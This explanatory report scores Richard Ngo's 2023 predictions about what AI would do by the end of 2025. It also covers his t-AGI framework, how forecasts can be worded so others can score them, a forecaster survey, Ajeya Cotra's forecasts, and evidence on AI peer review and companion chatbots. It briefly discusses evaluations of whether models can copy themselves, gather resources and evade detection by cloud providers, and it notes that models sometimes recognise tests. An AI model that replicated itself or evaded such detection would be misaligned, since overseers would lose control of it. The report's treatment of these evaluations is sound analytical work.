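# Richard Ngo's dated AI predictions: how they were written and how they turned out

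## What Ngo predicted in 2023, and why he put dates on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as arrival, which makes many forecasts about it hard to check. In May 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a short post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, adapted from two of his Twitter threads. He ranked AI systems by how long a human expert would need to do the same work. He also listed ten things he expected neural networks to do by the end of 2025, and four that the best humans would still do better. Others have scored the list since that deadline passed.

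Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, but he wrote in 2023 that his predictions did not draw on any OpenAI-specific information. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, said he worked on AI governance and forecasting there and had previously been a research engineer at DeepMind. He is now independent, according to the profile *Richard Ngo* from MATS, an AI safety research programme.

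### Ranking AI by human working time

Ngo proposed treating AGI as a spectrum instead of a single threshold. He defined a t-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo set aside how many copies of an AI run and for how long, because he expected that the hard part would be doing a task at all, and that a system able to do it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. He compared AIs with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding is not well defined.

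| Human time t | Examples of work at which a t-AGI would need to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, most tasks in white-collar jobs (such as diagnosing patients) |
| 1 day | Developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
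| 1 month | Carrying out medium-term plans (such as founding a startup), making novel scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo's time scale stops at one year because he thinks people can almost always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into subtasks that do not require the full context. One reader objected that gaining expertise in a field takes more than a year, and that an AI unable to learn new professions would still leave work for humans. Ngo added a second number, n, to describe systems that outperform any individual person. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n humans working together for time t, and by "superintelligence" he usually meant a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

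He judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. In the comments, he also guessed how fast t would grow.

Ngo ranked tasks by length because he thought staying coherent over time was difficult. He pointed out that people still struggle with it, although evolution presumably optimised them hard for it. Longer episodes also take language models further from their training data. Training on long tasks needs more computing power, a point he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, and more real-world time, which limits how much data a developer can gather. Ngo mentioned that current architectures might be bad at long tasks too, but he put little weight on this because he expected fixes.

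Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that what a person does with the time matters a great deal. He had once spent a month or two designing a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and by the end he could immediately answer new questions about it. Byrnes thought large language models would never be able to do a month of research of that kind, but might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month. Ngo replied that his framework already implied that the lidar research would need a one-month AGI. He also expected AI to write a passable summary of the book significantly sooner than it could match what a median expert could produce in a month. He agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but he predicted that it would do so over a shorter period than someone without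 the framework would expect, which evidence can support or contradict.

### The list for the end of 2025

Ngo predicted "with >50% credence" (credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is) that by the end of 2025 neural networks would:

1. Have human-level situational awareness, meaning that they understand that they are neural networks, how their actions interface with the world, and so on. The post links to a fuller definition.
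2. Beat any human at writing down effective multi-step real-world plans. This item proved controversial, and Ngo clarified that he meant any one human across a wide range of domains, and did not mean the best human in each domain. For example, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, AI would make better business plans than any individual human could.
3. Do better than most peer reviewers.
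4. Autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps, but not the most complex ones.
5. Beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes.
6. Write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books.
7. Generate coherent 5-minute films. Ngo had originally said 20 minutes, and wrote that he kept going back and forth after seeing recent AI videos.
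8. Pass the then-current version of the autonomous replication evaluations from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which OpenAI described in its system card for GPT-4. These tested whether a model could copy itself and gather resources without help. Ngo added that the networks would not be able to copy themselves out of secure servers, or avoid detection if cloud providers tried to detect them.
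9. Have become companions to some people: 5% of adult Americans would report having had multiple romantic or sexual interactions with a chat AI, and 1% would report having had a strong emotional attachment to one.
10. Show clear examples of emergent cooperation, in which AIs that share an environment and a complex task (such as writing a 1,000-line function) cooperate without any multi-agent training.

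In four areas he expected the best humans to keep their lead over neural networks, although they would work much more slowly:

- writing novels
- carrying a plan through robustly for multiple days
- making scientific breakthroughs, new theorems among them, although neural networks would have proved at least one such theorem
- typical manual labour tasks, compared with neural networks controlling robots.

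One reader asked whether Ngo meant over 50% for each of the ten claims or for all ten together. The first reading is much more plausible. Ten independent claims at 50% each would all come true about once in a thousand times, so better-than-even odds on the whole set would require great confidence in every claim, which Ngo did not express. He gave no separate probability for the four human advantages.

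He described the predictions as mostly based on his intuitions but informed by the framework, and they match it only loosely. Ten-minute office tasks lie between the one-minute and one-hour rungs, roughly where he expected AI to be. But he had put reviewing papers and developing apps on the one-day rung, above the level he expected AI to reach in a couple of years. That placement can still be consistent with his predictions, since a system that fails at most day-long tasks may succeed at particular ones. Among the human advantages, scientific discovery comes from the one-month rung, and a multi-day plan is long by definition. Manual labour is not on the ladder because the definition of t-AGI covers only cognitive tasks.

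### Why he made it public and dated it

Ngo called the value of his framework "ultimately an empirical matter". He had formulated it two years earlier but had not shared it widely, and he thought it had been useful for describing events since then. He conceded that readers should be warier than he was, because he would not have posted the framework if he had changed his mind about it.

Suppose twenty researchers each form a private framework, and five of the frameworks match the next two years by luck. The other fifteen researchers quietly drop theirs, while these five publish and truthfully report two years of success. A reader who sees only those five reports can't tell luck from insight. If all twenty had published dated predictions at the start, the reader would also see the fifteen failures.

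Because Ngo published the list in advance, he could not leave out his misses later, so these predictions don't need the discount he had asked readers to apply. Some selection bias remains, since people are more likely to revisit an old list that turned out well. A good score would also be better evidence of Ngo's judgment than of the framework's value, because so much of the list came from intuition.

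Philosophers of science have long distinguished between predicting facts and fitting a theory to facts already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, Karl Popper thought that pseudosciences could explain any conceivable event because their explanations were loose enough to adjust afterwards. He held that a scientific theory must risk being inconsistent with the data.

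Ngo had made a similar demand of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, in a series of published conversations in 2021. In one of them, they argued about expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky used to reason about how powerful AI would behave. In this theory, an agent weighs possible outcomes by how much it values them and how probable they are. Ngo asked him several times for successful predictions that people had made using the theory. He said that people easily overestimate how strongly the data favour an elegant theory, and described making falsifiable predictions as "approximately the only reliable way to avoid it".

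Yudkowsky thought that this standard would lead people to throw out good theories, such as evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. He said no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, though a sceptic can dismiss the prediction as common sense. He argued that a theory as basic as expected utility rarely produces striking new predictions, because people have already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. He added that political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions, often without a clearly stated theory. His own policy was to be very confident where a detailed theory had made correct advance predictions, and to proceed with less confidence elsewhere. Ngo accepted that fitting past data is important evidence, but replied that people have also misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is very difficult to judge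 who has done so without asking them for advance predictions.

Neither persuaded the other. But Ngo's position seems stronger for a framework like t-AGI, because it concerns the order in which AI will acquire abilities, which anyone can observe within a few years. By his own rough dating, he already had the framework in mind when he was pressing Yudkowsky, and he held himself to the same demand in his 2023 list.

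In a later conversation in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on such a test. They discussed whether Yudkowsky had predicted, around 2008 to 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that no such predictions especially came to mind, and that his model was not supposed to produce them except in rare cases. Ngo then looked for an experiment whose result they would predict differently. He suggested giving a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence a month with an economics textbook and comparing that person's answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, so the person and the model would not have learned from comparable data. They also considered whether AI might write well-reviewed scientific papers before it could do real science. Yudkowsky thought this was possible because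 he put little trust in the review system. Ngo found that position reasonable but said that it made opposing predictions harder to find.

Three years later, in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo (2024) returned to the question of how to judge theories. He criticised the idea that people should ideally reason by assigning credences to statements that are either true or false, and preferred to judge whole models by how close they come to the truth. Newtonian mechanics, for instance, is further from the truth than general relativity but much closer than Aristotle's physics. He still thought credences useful in simple cases, such as bets and prediction markets, where people have already set out all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

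*Why I'm not a Bayesian* is relevant to how to read Ngo's own forecasts, though it does not argue for dated forecasts. Each item on the 2023 list is meant to come out true or false, so it makes sense to assign it a credence. The t-AGI framework is a model, and by the essay's standard it could be partly right however many of the predictions come true. Ngo also complained in the essay that public discussion suffers when people do not separate credences based on rigorous models from those based on vague speculation. He described his list as mostly intuition, so he at least told readers which kind they were getting.

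### The padded deadline

The end of 2025 was later than Ngo expected. He wrote that his actual predictions were mostly "more like 2 years", but that other people would apply different evaluation standards, so 2.75 years, counted from the original thread, seemed more robust. That dates the thread to about the end of March 2023, and his actual expectation to about the end of March 2025. The extra nine months allowed for disagreement about what counts as success. AI might be able to write an app or a short story good enough for Ngo by the spring, but not one good enough for a stricter judge until the winter.

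The margin makes the ten positive predictions safer but the four about human advantages riskier, because those advantages had to last nine months longer. A strict judge would help Ngo on those four, though, by being slower to declare that AI had overtaken the best humans. The margin also affects how much credit he should get for timing, since a prediction counts as correct if the ability arrived in November 2025, even though that is later than he privately expected.

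### His other forecasts

Ngo invited readers to give median dates for his items and to add specific predictions of their own, but he appears to have published few other dated forecasts himself. In the 2021 conversations, he thought it plausible that GPT-3 could outdo a "village idiot" at saying something interesting about advanced science, and more plausible that GPT-4 would, but neither he nor Yudkowsky attached a date or probability to this. Jessica Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes dated predictions from dozens of people but none from Ngo. Taylor calls it a convenience sample, so his absence is only weak evidence that he has made few others.

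## How to word a prediction so that others can score it

Ngo added extra time to his deadline because he expected judges to apply different standards. Forecasters can also prevent some of that disagreement by specifying the claim, the level of performance required, the date, the probability and the judge in the prediction itself. Ngo specified some of these carefully and left others open.

### The claim

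The planning item covers only writing plans. In the first of his three clarifications, Ngo said that written plans don't get anyone very far, because the best plans are often "try X, see what happens, iterate". He separately listed carrying out a plan over multiple days as a human advantage. If an AI wrote the better plan but a person was better at carrying one out, both predictions would be right.

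Some items contain several claims. The item on award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books could turn out half true, and Ngo gave no rule for scoring that. A combined claim is also less likely to come true than either of its parts. If a forecaster gives each half a 70% chance and the halves are independent, the pair has a 49% chance and no longer belongs on a list of things above 50%. In the replication item, Ngo predicted that neural networks would pass ARC's tests but wouldn't be able to copy themselves out of secure servers or avoid detection. An AI more capable than he expected would make part of that item false.

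Most of the items describe what networks will be able to do, so it is unclear whether someone must have demonstrated the ability by the deadline for the prediction to count as correct. The companion item avoids this problem because it concerns what Americans will report.

### The threshold

One reader of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, whose first language is not English, asked whether "any" in "beat any human" meant all humans or one picked at random. Another replied that it usually means each person individually, which is a much higher bar than beating a random person.

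Ngo's other two clarifications lowered the bar for planning. Suppose an AI writes better business plans than almost anyone, but a veteran restaurateur beats it on restaurants and a shipping executive beats it on shipping. The AI would fail if it had to beat the best human in each domain. On Ngo's reading it passes, provided neither expert could match its average over a wide range of industries. This standard is much easier for a system with broad knowledge to meet, since no person is an expert in everything. His McKinsey example specifies which plans to average over, but nobody is likely to run the comparison, because one person would have to write a plan for every business that has hired the firm.

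The prediction about ten-minute computer tasks uses "any" for both the humans and the tasks, and Ngo did not clarify the wording. Under a strict reading, one person who is better than AI at one such task would refute it. The prediction is far easier to satisfy if the averaging rule for planning also applies here.

Ngo lowered the film threshold from 20 minutes to 5. An AI that could make coherent films of up to eight minutes would meet the new threshold but not the old one. He printed the old figure beside the new one, so readers can see that he changed his mind before anyone knew the outcome. The threshold specifies only length, so judges can still disagree about whether a film is coherent.

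Ngo also did not define "better" in "better than most peer reviewers." "Most" means more than half, but "better" could mean catching more errors or writing comments that help authors more. He also excluded "the most complex" apps without saying how complex an app had to be to be excluded.

The item on AI companions is the most precise on the list. It specifies a population (adult Americans), two percentages (5% and 1%) and a kind of evidence (what people report), so a survey can settle it. A pollster would still have to decide how to ask about a "strong" emotional attachment, and 1% is hard to measure because it would be only ten people in a random sample of 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

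### The date

The end of 2025 is an unambiguous deadline, but you can learn little from a single deadline about when a forecaster expects an event. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone with over 50% credence that it will happen by the end of 2025 has a median before then, but it could be a month or two years earlier. Ngo's own two-year estimate narrows the range for the list as a whole, but he did not say which items were exceptions.

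Ngo also specified which version of a test he meant. His replication item refers to the "current version" of ARC's evaluations, so the prediction stays the same if the evaluators later make their tests harder.

### The probability

"Over 50%" shows that Ngo thought an event more likely than not, but not how sure he was. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, requires an exact probability. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

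Suppose two forecasters publish the same ten predictions, and six come true. One gave each prediction a 51% chance, so the six successes score 0.49² = 0.24 each and the four failures score 0.51² = 0.26 each, for an average of about 0.25. The other gave each prediction a 90% chance, so the successes score 0.01 each and the failures score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. The second forecaster was badly overconfident, but both could truthfully have published the list under the heading "over 50%".

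If nine of the ten came true, the confident forecaster would score 0.09 and the cautious one 0.24. With Ngo's wording, readers couldn't detect overconfidence if many items failed, or credit him for justified confidence if nearly all came true. They also can't tell whether he was nearly certain of some items and close to even odds on others.

Ngo does not appear to have answered the reader who asked whether the 50% applied to each item or to all ten jointly. If the ten items were independent and each had a 60% chance, the chance of all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For a 50% chance of all ten, each would need a chance of about 93%. The items are not independent, because faster AI progress would make most of them more likely. This raises the chance of all ten, but that chance cannot exceed the chance of the least likely item.

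### The judge

Ngo did not say who would decide whether his predictions had come true. Some predictions imply a judge, such as a prize jury for the short stories. "Publishable" suggests a publisher, but leaves open whether one must have accepted a book. Readers have to decide what counts as a "clear example" of cooperation.

The nine months of padding help little if people disagree about the standard, such as what would show that a neural network understands that it is a neural network.

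### Ngo's call to others

Ngo asked readers for median dates and new predictions, and a few responded. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expected that whatever AI still couldn't do at the end of 2025, it would be able to do by the end of 2027, though manual labour might take another year or two. He also gave a different forecast of how fast t would grow. Another reader created prediction markets on Ngo's predictions.

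### A survey with the same questions for everyone

In the AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024, 421 forecasters gave numbers for where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were early in AI careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with two other organisations.

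| Question | Level at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real issues in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
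| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the survey gives little evidence about whose long-range view is right.

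Predictions with precise numbers still had wording problems. Some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, so their forecasts partly reflected what they thought companies would publish. The revenue baseline used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI put the true starting point at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

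The starting point also changed while people were answering, because OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. The leaderboard results in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* therefore distinguish 138 people who answered before the announcement from 275 who answered after it.

Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. OpenAI then dropped the persuasion category, so that question could not be answered. The other three ratings all rose. The median forecaster had given a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

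### Cotra's paired forecasts

A high rank in the survey shows only that a forecaster did better than others. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third, but when she scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also predicted revenue of about $17 billion.

She gave medians with ranges for 2026. Her median for combined annualised AI revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of revenue below $60 billion and a 20% chance of revenue above $300 billion. With enough such forecasts, readers can check whether about 60% of the results fall inside the ranges.

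She also forecast the longest time horizon that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, would report. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Her median forecast was 24 hours, when the longest horizon in January was just under 5. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). But METR had few very long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a precisely defined quantity can become very hard to measure before the deadline.

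In each of five areas, Cotra chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | About 80% likely | Status, August 2026 | About 20% likely | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
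| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a somewhat coherent 4-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by the end of the year |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
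| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Unlike "over 50%", these numbers can produce a meaningful score. If four of the five easier tasks succeed and four of the five harder ones fail, as Cotra expected, her Brier score will be 0.16. An August review can confirm successes but not the final score, because AI may still complete the remaining tasks by December.

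Cotra specified much that Ngo had left open. The AI could spend about as much on computing as a person would cost for the same task. She would judge whether the longer film could pass for a festival entry, and where a test was impractical she would rely on friends who understood AI well. In August she also relied heavily on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that this had probably not happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but called the result unclear, partly because an AI might be able to organise the party with more trouble and expense than it is worth.

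Cotra's mathematics prediction was worded to require a paper. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She still called the prediction "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

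She decided that her two video thresholds were too close together, because making four coherent minutes may involve most of the difficulty of making ten. The standard for Slay the Spire 2 also changed between the two posts. In January the AI had to match "a top player" after some time to learn the game, while the August version specifies a top player with 50 hours of play. The AI results she cited were well below both standards, so the change didn't affect the verdict, but it could have in a closer case.

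Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not think this should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the near-full automation of AI research. As one reason, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. The same bias could affect any list written to be easy to score.

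### Taylor's collection and who chooses to predict

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* covers forecasts that people made in their own words. Taylor evaluated twelve forecasts about 2025 and judged only one fully correct, Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks. Taylor judged that nine of the others overestimated AI.

Taylor warns of a selection effect in which people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. The AI Digest survey avoided part of this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Its respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, yet their median forecasts were more often too low than too high. Taylor's tally is therefore weak evidence that forecasters in general overestimate AI. Ngo's list is less exposed to this selection effect than a typical bold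 prediction, because he also named things that AI would not do.

The verdicts in *2025 in AI predictions* also show how much wording matters. One person predicted a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so the prediction was clearly wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense", rejecting the number of lines as a measure. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than "any single human" in 2025. Taylor called that mostly false, but found it hard to evaluate because AI is much better at some things than at others.

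## Scoring the ten things AI was predicted to do by the end of 2025

Only AI systems that existed by 31 December 2025 count towards Ngo's ten positive predictions, though later studies of those systems can be used as evidence. Each prediction gets two verdicts. The literal verdict is based on Ngo's words and published clarifications, and the lenient verdict is based on the easiest reading that still fits what he seems to have meant. "Cannot be settled" means no known result matches the wording closely enough, though a little-known test could still settle it.

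Ngo does not appear to have scored the list himself. The verdicts below are this report's own, and he might disagree with some of them.

| Prediction | Literal | Lenient | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level situational awareness | Cannot be settled | Probably true | Models could describe what they are and sometimes recognised tests, but "human-level" has no agreed standard |
| 2. Beat any human at writing plans | Cannot be settled | Cannot be settled | Nobody is known to have run the comparison Ngo described |
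| 3. Do better than most peer reviewers | Probably true | True | Experts rated one AI's criticisms above those of the best human reviewer |
| 4. Design, code and distribute whole apps | Probably true | True | Commercial services built simple apps and put them online |
| 5. Beat any human on any ten-minute computer task | False | Cannot be settled | A prediction market that invited counterexamples resolved NO |
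| 6. Write award-winning stories and publishable books | Cannot be settled | Half true | An AI-generated story won a minor prize, but "publishable" is undefined |
| 7. Generate coherent 5-minute films | Probably false | True | People made longer films out of AI clips, but did much of the work |
| 8. Pass ARC's 2023 replication tests | Cannot be settled | Cannot be settled | GPT-4 failed, and no later result on the same tests is known |
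| 9. 5% of US adults report romantic or sexual chats with AI, 1% a strong attachment | Probably true | True | Surveys found figures well above both thresholds, for slightly different questions |
| 10. Emergent cooperation between AIs | Cannot be settled | Probably true | AIs shared out work, but their training is mostly secret |

On the literal reading, three of the ten predictions are true or probably true, two are false or probably false, and five cannot be settled. On the lenient reading, six are true or probably true, and none is clearly false.

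### Ten-minute computer tasks

The forecaster Peter Wildeford turned this prediction into a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a group forecast. The question was *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* (LLMs are large language models). Wildeford planned to ask in January 2026 for ten-minute tasks at which AI still did worse than a typical worker. He would judge each counterexample himself and allow 48 hours of discussion before resolving the market. He did not trade in it because the result depended on his judgement.

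Wildeford counted Manifold's users as typical white-collar workers, except for anyone with a skill he wouldn't expect more than 10% of them to have. So a specialist couldn't disprove the prediction with a task that few office workers could do. One trader who bet on YES thought this rule excluded many of the hardest tasks.

Commenters asked which tasks would count. One had spent five to ten minutes adding an autosave feature to some column filters, and argued that GPT-4 could not have done it without knowing the codebase. The reply was that this task would count. Scheduling a meeting by email and finding data on mortality by age in Cambodia would also count. Making a video call to your boss while pretending to be in the office would not, because it involves faking a human identity. Nobody answered questions about websites that block bots or about how much work people could put into the AI's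 instructions.

Because Ngo wrote "any", a single failure refutes the prediction. One trader pointed out that two leading 2024 models had completed about half of a set of tasks lasting 4 to 15 minutes. The trader added that this figure measured average performance, while the market was about the worst case.

Suppose an AI beats a typical worker at 99% of ten-minute tasks. Most people would say that it is better at such tasks. But if someone picks 500 of them at random, the chance that the AI wins every time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. People looking for counterexamples also choose tasks where they expect AI to fail, rather than picking at random.

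Traders on Manifold gave the prediction a 25% chance in January 2025, and by August the price had fallen to 14%. Wildeford resolved the market to NO on 17 January 2026 but did not say on its page which counterexample had decided it. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport described a relevant failure in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025*. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. One such case is weak evidence about average performance, but it would refute a claim about every task if no better system existed by December.

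Wildeford's version was easier to satisfy than Ngo's because AI had to beat typical workers, not "any human". If AI failed the easier version, it also failed the original. Wildeford noted one exception, which is that he expected to consider only publicly available models, so an unreleased model could have made Ngo right without anyone knowing. That seems very unlikely, because the model would have needed to have no weak spots.

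The lenient reading applies Ngo's averaging rule for planning here, so AI has to win only on average across a wide range of tasks. The best AI score on the OSWorld computer tasks at the end of 2025 was about the same as the score people got when the benchmark's creators tested them. A tie on one benchmark isn't enough to show that AI was ahead in general.

### Peer review

Jacob Pfau, an AI researcher, planned to settle this prediction by asking Ngo. Under the rules of Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, he would ask in January 2026 how AI compared with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine learning conference. He would ask about two abilities separately:

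- whether people prefer the AI's reviews when they don't know who wrote them
- whether the AI is better at spotting important errors.

If Ngo thought AI had passed only one of these tests, the market would resolve to 50%. If he didn't reply, Pfau would use his own credence.

One trader objected that average performance was the wrong measure. Most papers have no disastrous technical flaw, so a reviewer who never finds one can still look good on most papers. The trader compared this to an airport scanner that always reports "no bomb", which would be right almost every time but would miss every bomb. On this view, a fair test needs well-written papers with real flaws.

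Pfau agreed that this might be the more important question, but he didn't think it was the one Ngo had asked. "Most peer reviewers" suggests ordinary reviewers working on ordinary papers, many of whom are easy to outperform. After a quick look at reviews of papers that ICLR rejected in 2024, Pfau estimated that more than 10% made no substantial comment on the paper's content. His reading is closer to Ngo's words, but the scanner example is still a good reason to test error-spotting separately, as Pfau's rules did.

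The same trader complained that Pfau had become the second-largest holder of YES shares in a market with a subjective outcome. Pfau answered that Ngo would decide the outcome. He had also promised to sell his shares before resolving the market if Ngo stayed silent and the price was between 20% and 80%. The price was 73% in August 2025. It is unclear whether Ngo ever answered or how the market resolved.

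The best evidence comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All three came out in the last two months of 2025, so they count. The researchers took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, gave the AIs the versions that the human reviewers had seen, and split every review into individual criticisms. 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

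On a measure combining all three criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two AIs' scores did not differ significantly from the top-rated human's. All three AIs beat the lowest-rated human on every measure. The AIs made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but they had an advantage because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

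The format may have helped the AIs. The researchers told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who lists only the best few points can get a higher average score than one who also lists minor ones. The AIs also had to attach quotations as evidence, which journals don't usually require of human reviewers.

Kim and colleagues measured how often different reviewers raised the same issues, rather than planting errors for them to find. A single AI raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human did (25.8%). About a quarter of the AIs' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer made. But the AIs agreed with each other far more than humans did, so a panel of three AIs would offer less variety than a panel of three people. The researchers concluded that AI reviewers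 should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

Organisers of the AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews on a much larger scale, for all 22,977 main-track submissions. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and conference reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews on several important points, including technical accuracy. They also said that the AI misread some equations and tables, struggled to tell major problems from minor ones and wrote too much. OpenAI sponsored the conference and supplied the computing credits for the pilot.

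Results from ICLR 2026 are less favourable to AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares how well human and AI review scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the result was 0.82 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores. For papers with at least two of each, the gap was smaller, with 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores.

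This is weaker evidence against Ngo than it looks. People made the final decisions after the reviews came in, and they may have trusted the human reviewers more. Acceptance is also a noisy standard. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Kim and colleagues cite this result as a reason to judge the criticisms directly.

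Ngo predicted that AI would do better than most reviewers, not that it would be safe to use alone. The *Nature* comparison supports this prediction on overall quality, even against the strongest human on each paper. Taken literally, the prediction probably came true, but none of these studies directly tested whether AI catches serious hidden flaws more often than people do.

### Companion chatbots

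In the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll of Brigham Young University described the most relevant survey. They and their colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 US adults, including an extra 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, and used quotas to match the national population by sex, age and ethnicity. The results later appeared in a journal, according to Dolan's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (2025).

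| Group | Had chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner | Used AI romantic companions for sexual purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 30 | 31% | 14% |
| Women aged 18 to 30 | 23% | 7% |
| Older men | 15% | 5% |
| Older women | 10% | 3% |
| Everyone surveyed | 19% | 7% |

The overall figures are probably too high for the whole country, perhaps because of the extra young adults. People aged 18 to 30 make up only about a fifth of American adults. If they are given that weight, the figures for the four groups imply that about 15% of adults had chatted with a simulated partner and about 5% had done so for sexual purposes.

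Ngo's prediction was about "multiple" interactions, but the survey's main question was whether people had ever had one. Someone who tried a chatbot once out of curiosity would count towards the 19% but not towards Ngo's 5%. If 15% of adults had tried it, Ngo would be right only if a third of them had done it again.

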